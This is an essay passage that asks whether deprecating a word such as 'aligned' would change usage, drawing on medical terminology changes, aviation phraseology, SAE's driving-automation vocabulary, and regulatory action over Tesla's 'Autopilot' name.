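Even if an experiment showed that "aligned" misleads auditors, deprecating the word would help only if people stopped using it. Medicine offers some evidence on whether they would. Regulators, hospital inspectors, journal editors and medical societies have all told doctors which words to use, and in several cases someone later counted how many people complied. Some of these groups could reject a report or fault a hospital over a word, while others could only request the change.

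### A dictionary that translates words instead of banning them

MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, is the most widely used of these vocabularies, and it doesn't try to stop anyone from using a word. It lists terms for symptoms, diseases, medical procedures and the side effects of drugs. It came out of an international effort to harmonise drug regulation. Companies and regulators use it to exchange information before and after a product goes on sale, as *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* explains.

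When a patient develops joint pain after starting a new drug, the report may say "joint pain", "painful joints" or "arthralgia", depending on who wrote it. A coder chooses the closest lowest level term in MedDRA, and the dictionary supplies the levels above it. The table shows each step from the report up to the highest level. The example comes from *Self-reported use of cannabidiol as a substitute or adjunct for approved medications*, and the number of terms at each level in version 26.1 comes from *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*.

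| Level | Number of terms | The joint pain report |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | 87,592 | Joint pain |
| Preferred term | 26,180 | Arthralgia |
| High level term | 1,855 | Joint related signs and symptoms |
| High level group term | 354 | Joint disorders |
| System organ class | 27 | Musculoskeletal and connective tissue disorders |

Each lowest level term belongs to only one preferred term, so all three versions of the report end up under "arthralgia" and an analyst can count them together. A preferred term can belong to more than one system organ class, so someone searching for lung problems can find pneumonia, although it is also an infection.

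MedDRA's preferred terms resemble ISO's, but MedDRA allows other words more freely. According to *Comparative Safety Profiles of Biosimilars vs. Originators Used in Rheumatology*, the lowest level terms include synonyms and variants. Patients and doctors can therefore go on saying "joint pain", and only the coder has to know that the official word is "arthralgia".

Regulators in the European Union and Japan require companies to code side effects in MedDRA, and the main American and European databases of side effects use it too. As a result, nearly all of these side effect reports use MedDRA terms. This is not evidence that MedDRA has changed how doctors talk, since nobody designed it to.

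The shared coding helps researchers compare side effects across trials. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* describes how researchers did this for many trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. The trials had recorded side effects in different formats, so the researchers converted them all to MedDRA and could then look for the same event in every trial.

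A vocabulary this detailed can also scatter one problem across many terms. The influenza vaccine paper found the preferred terms too fragmented and regrouped them one level up. Even with an official dictionary and training, its two coders sometimes classified the same event differently. Their agreement score was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A regulator that collects reports of AI incidents could copy this method. A company might write that its agent "was misaligned", and a coder would record that it deleted files without permission. The regulator could then count such deletions whatever each company called them. This would work only if the reports described what happened, because a coder could not infer a deletion from "was misaligned" alone.

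### The "Do Not Use" list

Doctors' abbreviations can be dangerous when they are easy to misread. A nurse who takes the "U" in "10U" of insulin for a zero will give 100 units instead of 10. "QD" means daily and "QOD" means every other day, but they look alike in hasty handwriting. "MS" can stand for either the painkiller morphine sulfate or a different drug, magnesium sulfate.

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about abbreviations in 2001 and in 2004 required hospitals to stop using a short list of them. Its *Facts about the Official “Do Not Use” List* gives a replacement for each, such as "unit" for "U" and "daily" for "QD". The list also includes "X.0 mg", because a reader who misses the decimal point will multiply the dose by ten. The ban applies to handwritten orders, preprinted forms and typed free text, but not to the built-in wording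 of hospital software.

The commission had considerable power, since its inspectors check whether hospitals comply and hospitals can use its accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. It urged hospitals to reach 100% compliance by the end of 2004, according to Relias Media's *ED Accreditation Update* (2004), but they did not. At one point inspectors were finding violations at 27% of the organisations they surveyed, and the commission dropped a requirement that each hospital add three abbreviations of its own, as *Adding to 'do not use' list requirement is dropped* reports. In 2006 inspectors were still finding violations at about 22% of organisations.

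Even with an inspector, a short list and an obvious replacement for every item, some hospitals still did not comply within two years. These percentages count hospitals, not prescriptions, so they don't show how often doctors wrote "QD".

Habit was part of the reason. A Stanford hospital official said in *Abbreviations* (2008) that medical schools were still teaching new doctors the banned forms. The hospitals interviewed said software worked better. Stanford's nurses complied more once they used templates that did not allow the abbreviations, and the University of Kentucky built the list into its drug-ordering system for doctors. The hospitals were reporting their own success, without a comparison group.

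*Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* (2025) supports the same conclusion. A hospital introduced software that offered to spell out abbreviations as doctors typed, and sent a short educational email. Abbreviations in discharge letters fell by 34.4%. The email may have contributed, but reminders alone had not worked well in the past.

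It is harder to show that the list prevented harm. Medmarx, a national database of medication errors, received nearly 30,000 reports of errors involving abbreviations from 2004 to 2006, and "QD" accounted for 43% of those that researchers could classify. Only 0.3% of the classified errors harmed a patient; somebody usually caught the mistake first. One fatal case involved "HD", which was not on the list. A doctor ordered an antiviral drug "with HD", meaning with haemodialysis, and staff read this as "TID", meaning three times daily.

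We also can't compare the number of reports before and after the commission's campaign. Abbreviations made up about 1% of reported errors before it and about 4.5% in the years after it began, most likely because hospital staff had learned to notice and report them. The list is still easy to defend, since writing "daily" instead of "QD" takes a doctor only a second or two longer. Writing a full test result instead of "aligned" would take engineers much more effort.

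### The BMJ's ban on "accident"

In June 2001 the BMJ, a leading British medical journal, banned inappropriate use of "accident" for injuries and the events that cause them. The complaint was about the word's connotations, not about people misreading it as another word, which makes it a closer parallel to "aligned". Davis and Pless (2001), in *BMJ bans "accidents"*, argued that people often understand an accident as unpredictable and therefore unavoidable, while most injuries are predictable and preventable. They quoted an earlier argument that "crash" describes what somebody saw, whereas "accident" also suggests an explanation that there is no evidence for. McDermott had objected to UNDERSTAND for much the same reason.

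Under the ban, editors could still judge each case, and authors could still use "accident" when quoting the official classification of diseases. Davis and Pless also accepted that some events, such as lightning strikes, might seem to be bad luck. For most uses they had a replacement, such as "motor vehicle crash" or "playground injury". But they could not find a general word for an event in which people may be hurt, killed or lucky to escape, so they offered "injident" as one possibility and asked readers for suggestions.

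Bijur had already described this gap in *What's in a name?* (1995). An injury is damage to a body, and an accident is the event that may cause it. If scaffolding collapses onto an empty pavement, safety researchers still want to study the collapse, but they can't call it an injury. Bijur agreed that "accident" was misleading and advised researchers against reviving it. But Bijur thought that people who dealt with the public would probably have to keep using the word, while insisting that accidents are preventable.

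The BMJ's *Politically correct—or just plain kooky?* (2001) reported a "flood" of responses from readers berating the journal for political correctness. Surveys of what people think "accident" means provided a stronger objection. In *How members of the public interpret the word accident* (1999), Girasek reported on telephone interviews with 943 American adults. Only 26% thought that fate controlled accidents, and 83% associated the word with preventability. The editors were right about predictability, since 71% thought that accidents could not be predicted.

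Later research did not support the editors' assumption about how readers understand "accident". Girasek (2023), in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?*, reviewed eleven studies from seven countries. In all of them, a majority of people (between 56% and 89%) thought the events were preventable, even though the researchers had used the word "accident". Two of the studies used "injury" instead for some participants, which made no difference to how preventable people thought the events were. Researchers could have tested the assumption before the editors banned the word, and had already tested it in part.

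The ban reduced the number of BMJ papers using "accident" in the title or abstract from about 20 a year to about four. Davis and Pless had counted 101 such papers in the five years from 1996 to 2000. Zielinski (2022), in *WHO: Injuries and violence are causing 1 in 12 deaths*, called the ban "a complete failure" because there had been 82 since January 2002.

That comparison is rough because the two searches may have used different methods, the BMJ may have published a different number of papers each year, and a count of titles and abstracts misses the main text. One reader, Bruggen, complained in *An accident?* of finding "lots of" accidents in a later BMJ editorial. Still, a fall of about four-fifths makes complete failure unlikely.

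Other journals followed. The Canadian Medical Association Journal, replying to a reader, promised to avoid "accident" for car crashes and other preventable incidents (Shepherd and Sibbald). The journal Injury Prevention still bars the word except in formal titles, such as the name of a charity. A diving medicine journal gave it up after a researcher's letter, *Diving injuries are (usually) no accident* (Buzzacott, 2015), but kept the old keywords so that people could still find earlier papers. An AI vocabulary would need to keep "alignment" as a keyword for the same reason.

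The ban had much less influence outside the journals. British newspapers kept using the word "accident", and in BMJ's *NYPD joins in banning the A word* (2013), Davis's co-author Pless recalled a storm of criticism and "general neglect on the part of many editors". The article marked a success, the New York police department's decision to write "collision" instead. The department also decided to send its specialist investigators to some crashes with critical injuries. Previously they had gone only to crashes in which somebody had died or seemed likely to. Bereaved families had campaigned for the reforms, so the new word was probably more a result of the change in attitude than a cause of it.

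### Two meanings of "sepsis"

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection. From the early 1990s, doctors divided it into three grades. A patient with an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fever and a fast pulse, had sepsis. If an organ was failing too, the diagnosis was severe sepsis, and if the patient's blood pressure stayed dangerously low despite treatment with fluids, it was septic shock.

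In 2016 the American and European societies of intensive care medicine redefined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a faulty response to infection. Doctors measure the dysfunction with a score for how well the organs are working. *Getting a consensus* (Machado, Assunção and colleagues, 2016) explains that the societies abolished the term "severe sepsis" because they wanted doctors to treat all sepsis as severe.

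| Patient | Before 2016 | Under the 2016 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, fever and fast pulse, with no organ failing | Sepsis | Not sepsis |
| The same patient with failing kidneys | Severe sepsis | Sepsis |

The societies could not make anyone else adopt the definition. The World Health Organization built it into ICD-11, the latest version of its classification of diseases, according to *SEPSIS-3.0*. But in October 2015, months before the redefinition, the agency that runs Medicare had introduced a hospital quality measure that relied on "severe sepsis", and the measure stayed in use. *The prevalence, risk factors, and outcomes of acute pulmonary embolism complicating sepsis*, a 2024 study of American hospital records, selected patients by the measure's codes, which still included one for severe sepsis.

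American hospitals therefore had to work with both definitions. A doctor who writes "sepsis" for a patient with failing kidneys is following the 2016 definition, but whoever completes the Medicare measure has to find out whether the patient had "severe sepsis". A researcher reading the record years later has to guess which definition the doctor used.

The two definitions identify quite different patients. *Comparing the validity of different ICD coding abstraction strategies* reports on German hospital records that included 70 patients with sepsis but no organ dysfunction under the old definition. Of these, 98% did not have sepsis under the new one. All 17 patients with severe sepsis still met the new definition. *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* cites an American comparison in which only 32% of the patients who met the 2016 criteria had codes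 that name sepsis directly. Including codes that imply sepsis, such as an infection together with organ failure, raised this to 66%.

Some of this confusion predates the 2016 redefinition. The German researchers also estimated how many adults had sepsis in hospital between 2007 and 2013. Their estimates ranged from 231 to 1,006 per 100,000 people a year, depending on which codes they counted. Hospital codes were already an unreliable guide to sepsis, and these studies can't show how much worse the redefinition made them.

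The choice of definition can also affect treatment. *Sepsis Definitions* (2017) objected that Medicare's definitions triggered a series of urgent treatments even though they did not match those in the research Medicare relied on. *Sepsis in silico* notes that the 2016 definition also has critics, who fear that doctors will recognise sepsis later if they look for organ dysfunction. Neither source measured whether patients fared worse because both definitions were in use.

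An AI committee could easily cause the same problem. If it rejected "fully autonomous" as redundant and told people to write "autonomous", the shorter word would take on a narrower meaning and make older documents misleading. Its terminology could also conflict with a law that keeps the old word, as the EU's AI Act does with "autonomy".

### New names for two illnesses

Japanese doctors used to call schizophrenia *seishin bunretsu byo*, or "mind-splitting disease". Critics proposed changing the name in 1993 because it was humiliating, and in 2002 it became *togo shitcho sho*, or "integration disorder". Patients, families, mental health professionals and Japan's society of psychiatrists accepted the new name, according to *Overview of Stigma against Psychiatric Illnesses and Advancements of Anti-Stigma Activities*.

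Many doctors had avoided telling patients what illness they had. In 2002, doctors told 37% of patients their diagnosis, and by 2004 they told 70%. The likely explanation is that "integration disorder" is easier to say to a frightened patient than "mind-splitting disease". Some of the rise might have happened anyway, since the share of inpatients who could report their own diagnosis grew from 16% in 1977 to 55% in 2014, a period that began 25 years before the new name. But the share of patients told by their doctors nearly doubled in two years, which is fast enough to suggest that the name mattered.

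The effect on stigma is less certain. Young Japanese people strongly associated the old name with "criminal", and the new name weakened the association, according to *Is schizophrenia disappearing?*. A systematic review cited in *Schizophrenia* also linked renaming to better attitudes. South Korea renamed the illness in 2011, but *Data-mining analysis of media frame effects on social perception of schizophrenia renaming* describes the findings on stigma as inconsistent across countries. It also notes that the news media often mention people with schizophrenia in stories about violent crime. A new name can't do much about that coverage, and may become stigmatized too if the coverage continues.

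Stigma was also a reason for renaming nonalcoholic fatty liver disease, a build-up of fat in the liver that heavy drinking does not explain. *From Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease to Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease* describes how liver associations from the United States, Europe and Latin America organised four rounds of surveys with 236 panellists. A new name was favoured by 74%, above the 67% threshold for agreement. In June 2023 the illness became metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease, or MASLD. The new name replaces "fatty" with "steatotic", which has the same meaning but which fewer patients will understand.

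The definition changed as well. Under the old one, doctors diagnosed the disease partly by ruling out other causes such as alcohol, while the new one requires at least one risk factor for heart and metabolic disease, such as diabetes. Most patients who had the old diagnosis also qualify for the new one, so liver specialists avoided most of the trouble that the sepsis redefinition caused.

Doctors did not change their habits as soon as the associations supported the name. *Embracing the principles of practice transfer to get the word out* (Carr, 2023) distinguished endorsing the name from adopting it. Carr had helped choose the name but admitted to promoting it in a "rather haphazard" way, for instance by telling patients as they came into the clinic. Editors acted more systematically. *Precipitous changes in nomenclature and definitions* (Malhi, Brown and colleagues, 2023) set out what the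 American association's journals expected of authors.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the two names like the one for "accident", but both still seem to be in use. European guidelines treat them as synonyms, according to *METABOLIC DYSFUNCTION-ASSOCIATED STEATOTIC LIVER DISEASE* (2025). An August 2026 review, *The NLRP3 inflammasome in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, uses the new name in its title but keeps the old terminology in the text because most of the existing literature uses it. One laboratory service made the change much more easily. According to *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)*, it put the new names into its computer-generated reports for doctors in 2024 and sent out a newsletter to explain them.

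### What the successes share

Banning or renaming a term seems to work best when somebody can correct the old word before a document goes out. The table shows whether this was possible in each case, and whether writers had a replacement with the same meaning.

| Case | Who could correct the old word, and when | Same meaning? | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDRA | Coders, before filing | Close enough to count | Almost complete in regulated reports |
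| "Do Not Use" list | Inspectors, long after the doctor wrote the order; software, during writing | Yes | Over a fifth of hospitals still failing in 2006 |
| "Accident" in the BMJ | Editors, before publication | Usually, but with no general noun | Use in titles and abstracts down by about four-fifths |
| "Severe sepsis" | Nobody with authority over both doctors and Medicare | No | Old and new definitions both in force |
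| Schizophrenia in Japan | Mainly doctors themselves | Yes | Wide acceptance |
| Fatty liver disease | Journal editors and laboratory software | Nearly | Old and new names both in use |

Hospitals still broke the "Do Not Use" rule, even though the commission had more power than the BMJ and offered better replacements. Its inspectors arrived after doctors had written the orders, whereas an editor reads every paper before it goes to print. When hospitals put the correction into their software, doctors saw it as they wrote orders.

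Japan's new name for schizophrenia is an exception to this pattern. Doctors adopted it because it made a hard conversation with patients easier, though no editor or inspector was there to enforce it. People may therefore change a word without supervision if the change helps them. The public got no such benefit from giving up "accident" and mostly kept using it.

Agreement among experts is not enough to make a new term replace an old one. Three-quarters of the panel wanted to rename fatty liver disease, but an author who summarises decades of research on "nonalcoholic fatty liver disease" has a practical reason to keep using the old name. In the case of sepsis, specialists abolished a term but lacked the authority to end its use, because Medicare's rules gave hospitals a reason to keep recording it.

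This pattern comes from six well-known cases, and it would be easy to find another pattern that fits them about as well. Vocabularies that everyone ignored from the start probably left less evidence to study. Uptake also doesn't prove benefit. The BMJ's editors largely got the wording they wanted in their own journal, but there is still no good evidence that this changed anyone's mind about injuries.

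### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A standards committee could copy some of medicine's methods by editing "aligned" out of its own documents, as the BMJ did with "accident", and by persuading regulators to put the preferred wording into the forms that companies fill in. But no one like a clinical coder or an independent editor reads a company's advertisements before publication.

Few people had a financial reason to defend the medical words, either. Hospitals didn't earn more by writing "QD", and patients were glad when Japanese psychiatrists replaced the insulting name "mind-splitting disease". A committee that deprecated "aligned" would be asking companies to give up a favorable description of their products.

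Doctors could usually agree on what the discouraged terms referred to. "U" and "unit" mean the same amount of insulin, and a crash is the same event whether or not a newspaper calls it an accident. People who call a model "aligned" may mean different properties, so there may be no single phrase that could replace the word in all their sentences. Sepsis is probably a better guide. Specialists had argued about its definition for more than twenty years, and after they changed it, hospitals ended up using two definitions.

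## What happened to rejected words in engineering and transport

Engineers who write vocabularies usually have no authority over advertisers, just as the doctors who redefined sepsis had none over Medicare. But engineers can often offer a measurement in place of the word they reject, and regulators have sometimes taken up their complaint. The examples range from building materials and watches to cars, where a standards body has rejected "autonomous" itself.

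### From "fireproof" and "waterproof" to ratings

Experts rejected "fireproof" long before ISO used it as an example of a misleading term. In 1903 an international fire prevention congress in London concluded that people should avoid the word in business, technical writing and legislation. The delegates preferred "fire-resisting", since materials last for different lengths of time at different temperatures, and they proposed grades of protection. That December a fire killed about 600 people in Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, whose owners had advertised it as "absolutely fireproof". The structure survived, so the word was nearly true of the walls, but it didn't describe the scenery or the exits.

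The congress could only recommend a change. Its preferred wording gained force over the following decades, as engineers agreed on standard furnace tests and building codes began to require walls that lasted a stated number of hours. The word "fireproof" is little help to an architect who needs a two-hour wall. But the old word survived. New York's fire department, which uses "fireproof" for a type of construction, has long told residents to find out whether their building is fireproof before they decide whether to leave during a fire.

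The US Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, pressed watch sellers in the 1960s to replace "waterproof" with "water resistant", and ISO's later standard for water-resistant watches also rules out the older word. Makers now often print a depth on the watch, such as 30 metres. This figure also misleads buyers, because it refers to a pressure test, and makers commonly advise against swimming in a watch marked 30 metres. A graded claim improves on an absolute one only if the buyer knows what the grade measures. Similarly, reporting that a model met a specification in 970 of 1,000 test conversations would improve on calling it "aligned" only if readers knew what the test measured.

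### "Take-off" after the Tenerife collision

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A KLM crew was waiting at the end of the runway while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along it. The controller read out the route KLM should fly once airborne, including a right turn "after take-off", but did not give permission to leave. KLM's co-pilot repeated the route and added that they were "now at take-off".

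The controller apparently thought this meant that the aircraft was in position and waiting, but it was already accelerating. The controller said "OK" and then told the crew to stand by for take-off, but the Pan Am crew transmitted at the same moment and the signals interfered. Each side had heard "take-off" used for something other than permission to take off. The fog and the captain's decision to go without clearance also contributed to the collision.

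Aviation authorities responded by restricting the use of "take-off". Under the phraseology of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, controllers say the word only when they clear an aircraft to take off or cancel that clearance. At other times they say "departure" or "airborne". A controller today would tell the crew to turn right "after departure", so nobody could mistake the instruction for permission to take off.

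Pilots and controllers learn these phrases in training and need licences to work. A pilot must repeat a take-off clearance so the controller can catch a mistake before the aircraft moves. Air traffic services record the exchanges, which lets supervisors and investigators check what people said. No comparable system supports any vocabulary for AI.

Compliance is still imperfect. When the International Air Transport Association surveyed about 2,000 pilots in 2011, over 40% reported encountering non-standard phraseology at least once per flight. The survey covered phrases of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often people misuse "take-off". The rule alone also doesn't explain why there hasn't been a second Tenerife, since airlines changed how crews work together and airports improved their ground radar. The case for the rule rests mainly on its logic and how little it requires. A small group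 of trained people must reserve one word for one purpose, and they have an obvious substitute for every other purpose.

### Why SAE rejects "autonomous"

SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial vehicle industries, addressed a much larger vocabulary in J3016, its standard terminology for driving automation, first issued in January 2014. SAE and ISO developed the latest edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in a joint working group. It has a section on deprecated terms. SAE objects to them because they are imprecise and therefore misleading, or because people often apply them to systems that do only part of the driving.

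| Deprecated term | SAE's main objection |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | People use it for anything automated, which hides whether the vehicle depends on outside communication; even advanced systems do not govern themselves |
| Self-driving | It can mean that no driver is present, that no user is doing the driving, or that a system is doing any part of it |
| Unmanned | It suggests an empty vehicle, and does not distinguish a remote human driver from an automated system |
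| Robotic | Any automation could count as robotic, so the word conveys nothing useful |

SAE's strongest objection to "autonomous" is that readers can't tell what a writer means by it. Some people use the word only for vehicles that can drive themselves everywhere, others use it for any automation at all, and some American states have defined it as something in between. An engineer who reads "autonomous vehicle" in a contract would have to ask which meaning applied.

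SAE also objects that lawyers use "autonomy" to mean self-government, whereas driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. But every computer program runs on algorithms, so by this argument no AI system could be autonomous, whatever it did. The argument also relies on a legal meaning that few car buyers are likely to have in mind.

In J3016, SAE objects to "autonomous" because people stretched the word until it meant "automated". But SAE acknowledges that robotics and AI researchers have long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. It also accepts that some driving systems may be autonomous, if they perform all their functions without outside help. A committee writing an AI vocabulary could therefore cite J3016 in favour of keeping "autonomous" in its older sense, though it would still have to decide how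 much independence the word requires.

SAE also advises against "automated vehicle". One car may have several features that automate different amounts of the driving, so SAE uses "automated" to describe the driving rather than the car. In place of the rejected words, it recommends phrases that state a level of automation. A parked car with a system that can steer and control its speed under the driver's supervision is a "Level 2 driving automation system-equipped vehicle". Once the driver switches the system on, "engaged" replaces "equipped". A taxi that a more advanced system is driving unsupervised might be a "Level 4 ADS-operated vehicle", where ADS stands for automated driving system.

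These phrases are exact, but car buyers are unlikely to use them. They are also easy to confuse. "Driving automation system" covers Levels 1 to 5, while "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3 to 5. Because the two are so similar, SAE recommends capitalising the narrower term, or abbreviating it where possible. A committee that replaced "reasoning" with several carefully distinguished technical phrases could easily create the same problem.

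SAE also deprecates one of its own terms, "driving mode", as imprecise. The first edition of J3016 used it for the conditions in which a feature can work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. SAE now calls these conditions the "operational design domain". It strongly discourages "control" too, because the word has many legal, technical and everyday meanings, but allows it with careful qualification. Writers should first describe the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs, and say what authority people and computers have. A similar rule might work for "aligned", which is also hard to replace with a single phrase.

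### Levels that the maker assigns

The levels describe how a person and a system divide the work of driving. At Level 1 the system steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the driver must keep supervising. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, while a person stays ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 it can bring the vehicle to safety without that person's help. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive, except in conditions a human driver couldn't handle either.

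These definitions are much clearer than "self-driving", but they don't show how well a system drives. SAE states that J3016 "imposes no requirements" and implies no judgement about performance. If a feature doesn't meet the definition of Level 4, it belongs at another level, and SAE considers it wrong to call the feature "unsafe" or "non-compliant" for that reason.

According to SAE, it isn't practical to specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level of driving automation. The level reflects the manufacturer's design intention, usually based on what the manufacturer knows from development and testing. A feature designed for Level 5 doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 because there is a road it can't handle. A Level 4 feature in a test car remains at Level 4 even if a test driver has to watch it throughout.

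This makes sense for deciding who is supposed to be watching the road. A Level 3 feature does not become a Level 4 feature because the driver falls asleep. But a buyer who wants to know whether the car can cope with heavy rain will learn little from the level number. The buyer needs to know at least the operational design domain, and would also want evidence that the feature performs well within it.

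Letting companies assign their own levels may also encourage them to choose a convenient one. If a law placed new duties on manufacturers at Level 3, a company could insist that it had designed its feature for Level 2. A scale for "aligned" would have the same weakness if developers graded their own models by what they intended. SAE's levels are a better guide for defining terms about responsibility than terms about performance.

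### Uptake among engineers, companies, governments and the press

Engineers appear to have accepted much of SAE's vocabulary. In 2022, SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, interviewed someone involved with J3016, who said that "autonomous" had been a deprecated term from the start and that the public had quickly taken to the word but engineers had not. The interviewee had a stake in the standard, though, and the magazine's title shows that SAE had not entirely given up the word.

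Other standards provide firmer evidence. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) refers readers to J3016 for driving tasks and uses its abbreviation ADS. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interviewee called J3016 "sort of the 'Constitution'" for definitions in the field and described several other committees' vocabularies developing around it. Engineers have to learn SAE's terms to follow these documents.

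Companies and public bodies have been more selective in following J3016. The magazine article mentions Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of nearly 90 members that teaches the public about the technology. J3016 advises against the term "automated vehicle". The US Department of Transportation adopted the standard's six levels in its "Federal Automated Vehicles Policy". When Heavy Duty Trucking reported this, the Senate was trying to pass a law on "self-driving vehicles". California's law defines "autonomous" vehicles.

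Some organisations have brought back the rejected word "autonomous" because they thought ordinary drivers would find it clearer. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, sorted the technology into assisted, automated and autonomous driving. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a similar scheme in 2021, in which the driver remains responsible in assisted mode, must resume driving on request in automated mode, and does not intervene in autonomous mode. Drivers can remember three words more easily than six numbered levels, and each German term comes with an instruction about what to do.

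Kim and colleagues found that news reports also use SAE's levels, so buyers come across them and may ask dealers for a car with a particular level. SAE states that the levels imply no order of merit or sophistication, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. But few people who see a scale from 0 to 5 will assume that, and Kim and colleagues note that people still refer to the levels as though they were ordered.

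The boundaries between levels also cause confusion. Kim and colleagues place "lane keeping assistance" at Level 1, but J3016 leaves it off the scale because it only intervenes briefly. The feature they describe keeps the car centred in its lane, which J3016 would place at Level 1 under a different name. If specialists writing about J3016 can use one of its terms differently, drivers will probably struggle with the terms too.

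One of SAE's guiding principles was that J3016 should be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". Kim and colleagues, by contrast, think the standard targets experts and is reaching readers for whom SAE did not write it. By SAE's principle, the standard has partly succeeded. Their study can't show how far, because it relied on a workshop of seven experts and selected examples from the media and owners' manuals.

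It does cite a survey result from Harms and colleagues: 92% of consumers in Europe thought that self-driving cars were already available to buy, when no car with a Level 3 system was yet on sale there. That measures confusion, not how often people used "self-driving", and nobody knows what the figure would have been without J3016. But seven years after SAE first issued its terminology, most buyers still had not learned the distinction it most wanted to make.

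Even people who explain the standard sometimes use the words it rejects. *Defining Automated Driving Systems in SAE J 3016-2021*, an article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), explains why SAE avoids "self-driving", but it also refers to "driverless cars" and captions a picture "self-driving car". These examples don't show how common the rejected words are, which would require tracking each phrase over time and separating engineering papers from advertisements and news. But they suggest that people adopted SAE's levels far more readily than its advice about which words to drop.

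The April 2021 edition remains the latest, and in the autumn of 2026 its ISO counterpart was still current but under review. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists August 2023 as the start of a joint ISO and SAE revision. The new edition could change the list of deprecated terms, but governments have already begun to write some of those terms into law.

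### California's case against "Autopilot"

"Autopilot" is not on SAE's list, although nearly half the drivers in the American survey of system names thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel while using a system with that name. The campaign groups Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018) asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to investigate Tesla's marketing of Autopilot. They argued that the cars did not reach the state's legal threshold for an autonomous vehicle, and that Tesla's statements about them were misleading and illegal.

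The DMV's case concerned advertising from May 2021, the month after SAE published its current edition. Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that needed a driver's supervision. It also told customers that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV says that in November 2023 it filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars.

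According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla defended the names by pointing to its many disclosures that drivers had to supervise the features. It also argued that "capability" referred to the future, when software updates would let the cars drive themselves. But it is unreasonable to expect an ordinary buyer to read a product name as a forecast. The disclosures also didn't remove the contradiction between calling a system fully self-driving and requiring a person to watch it. The administrative judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

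After a hearing in July 2025, Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV accepted the finding that both names were misleading but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

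California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations. Tesla could ignore SAE's recommendation without penalty, but it complied with the DMV because a month without a dealer licence would have stopped its sales in California.

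Tesla denied that it had misled anyone and asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*), so the DMV's finding may not stand. The new name is also a compromise, because the DMV accepted a qualification in brackets after words that suggest the opposite. As with the "AutonoDrive" training materials, some people who read "Full Self-Driving" may be misled even though the limit is stated.

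SAE did have some influence on the result. CBT News, a publication for car dealers, reported that the judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading because the technology did not let the cars operate at SAE Levels 3, 4 or 5. J3016 imposes no requirements of its own, but its levels gave the judge a way to say what Tesla's system lacked. The DMV could also point to California's definition of an autonomous vehicle. The regulator needed an agreed meaning to compare with Tesla's advertising, and a list of words to avoid would have been little use, particularly one that did not include "Autopilot".

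Private lawsuits have been harder to pursue. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers had not proved that they all saw the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court did not have to decide whether the claims were true, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. The case shows why a regulator may be better placed than customers to police a word, since the DMV could act on the advertising itself.

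### Britain's protected terms

California judged two names after a company had used them for years, whereas Britain chose to list words in advance. Section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government reserve words, symbols or marks for vehicles that it has authorised as self-driving. A business commits an offence if it uses a reserved word to promote or supply any other road vehicle to the people who will use it in Great Britain. Much as ICAO did with "take-off", the government keeps these protected terms in use but limits them to cases where they are supposed to be true.

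The power had no effect until ministers chose the words. They consulted on a list in 2025 and found strong support for protecting some terms. ITS UK (2025), an industry body for transport technology, agreed with the principle but warned that protected terms could cause further confusion, because vehicles with many different functions would arrive in stages.

On 1 July 2026 the government signed regulations listing the words, and on 7 July it laid them before Parliament (UK Parliament, *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026*). The regulations take effect on 7 January 2027, so businesses have until then to stop using the words.

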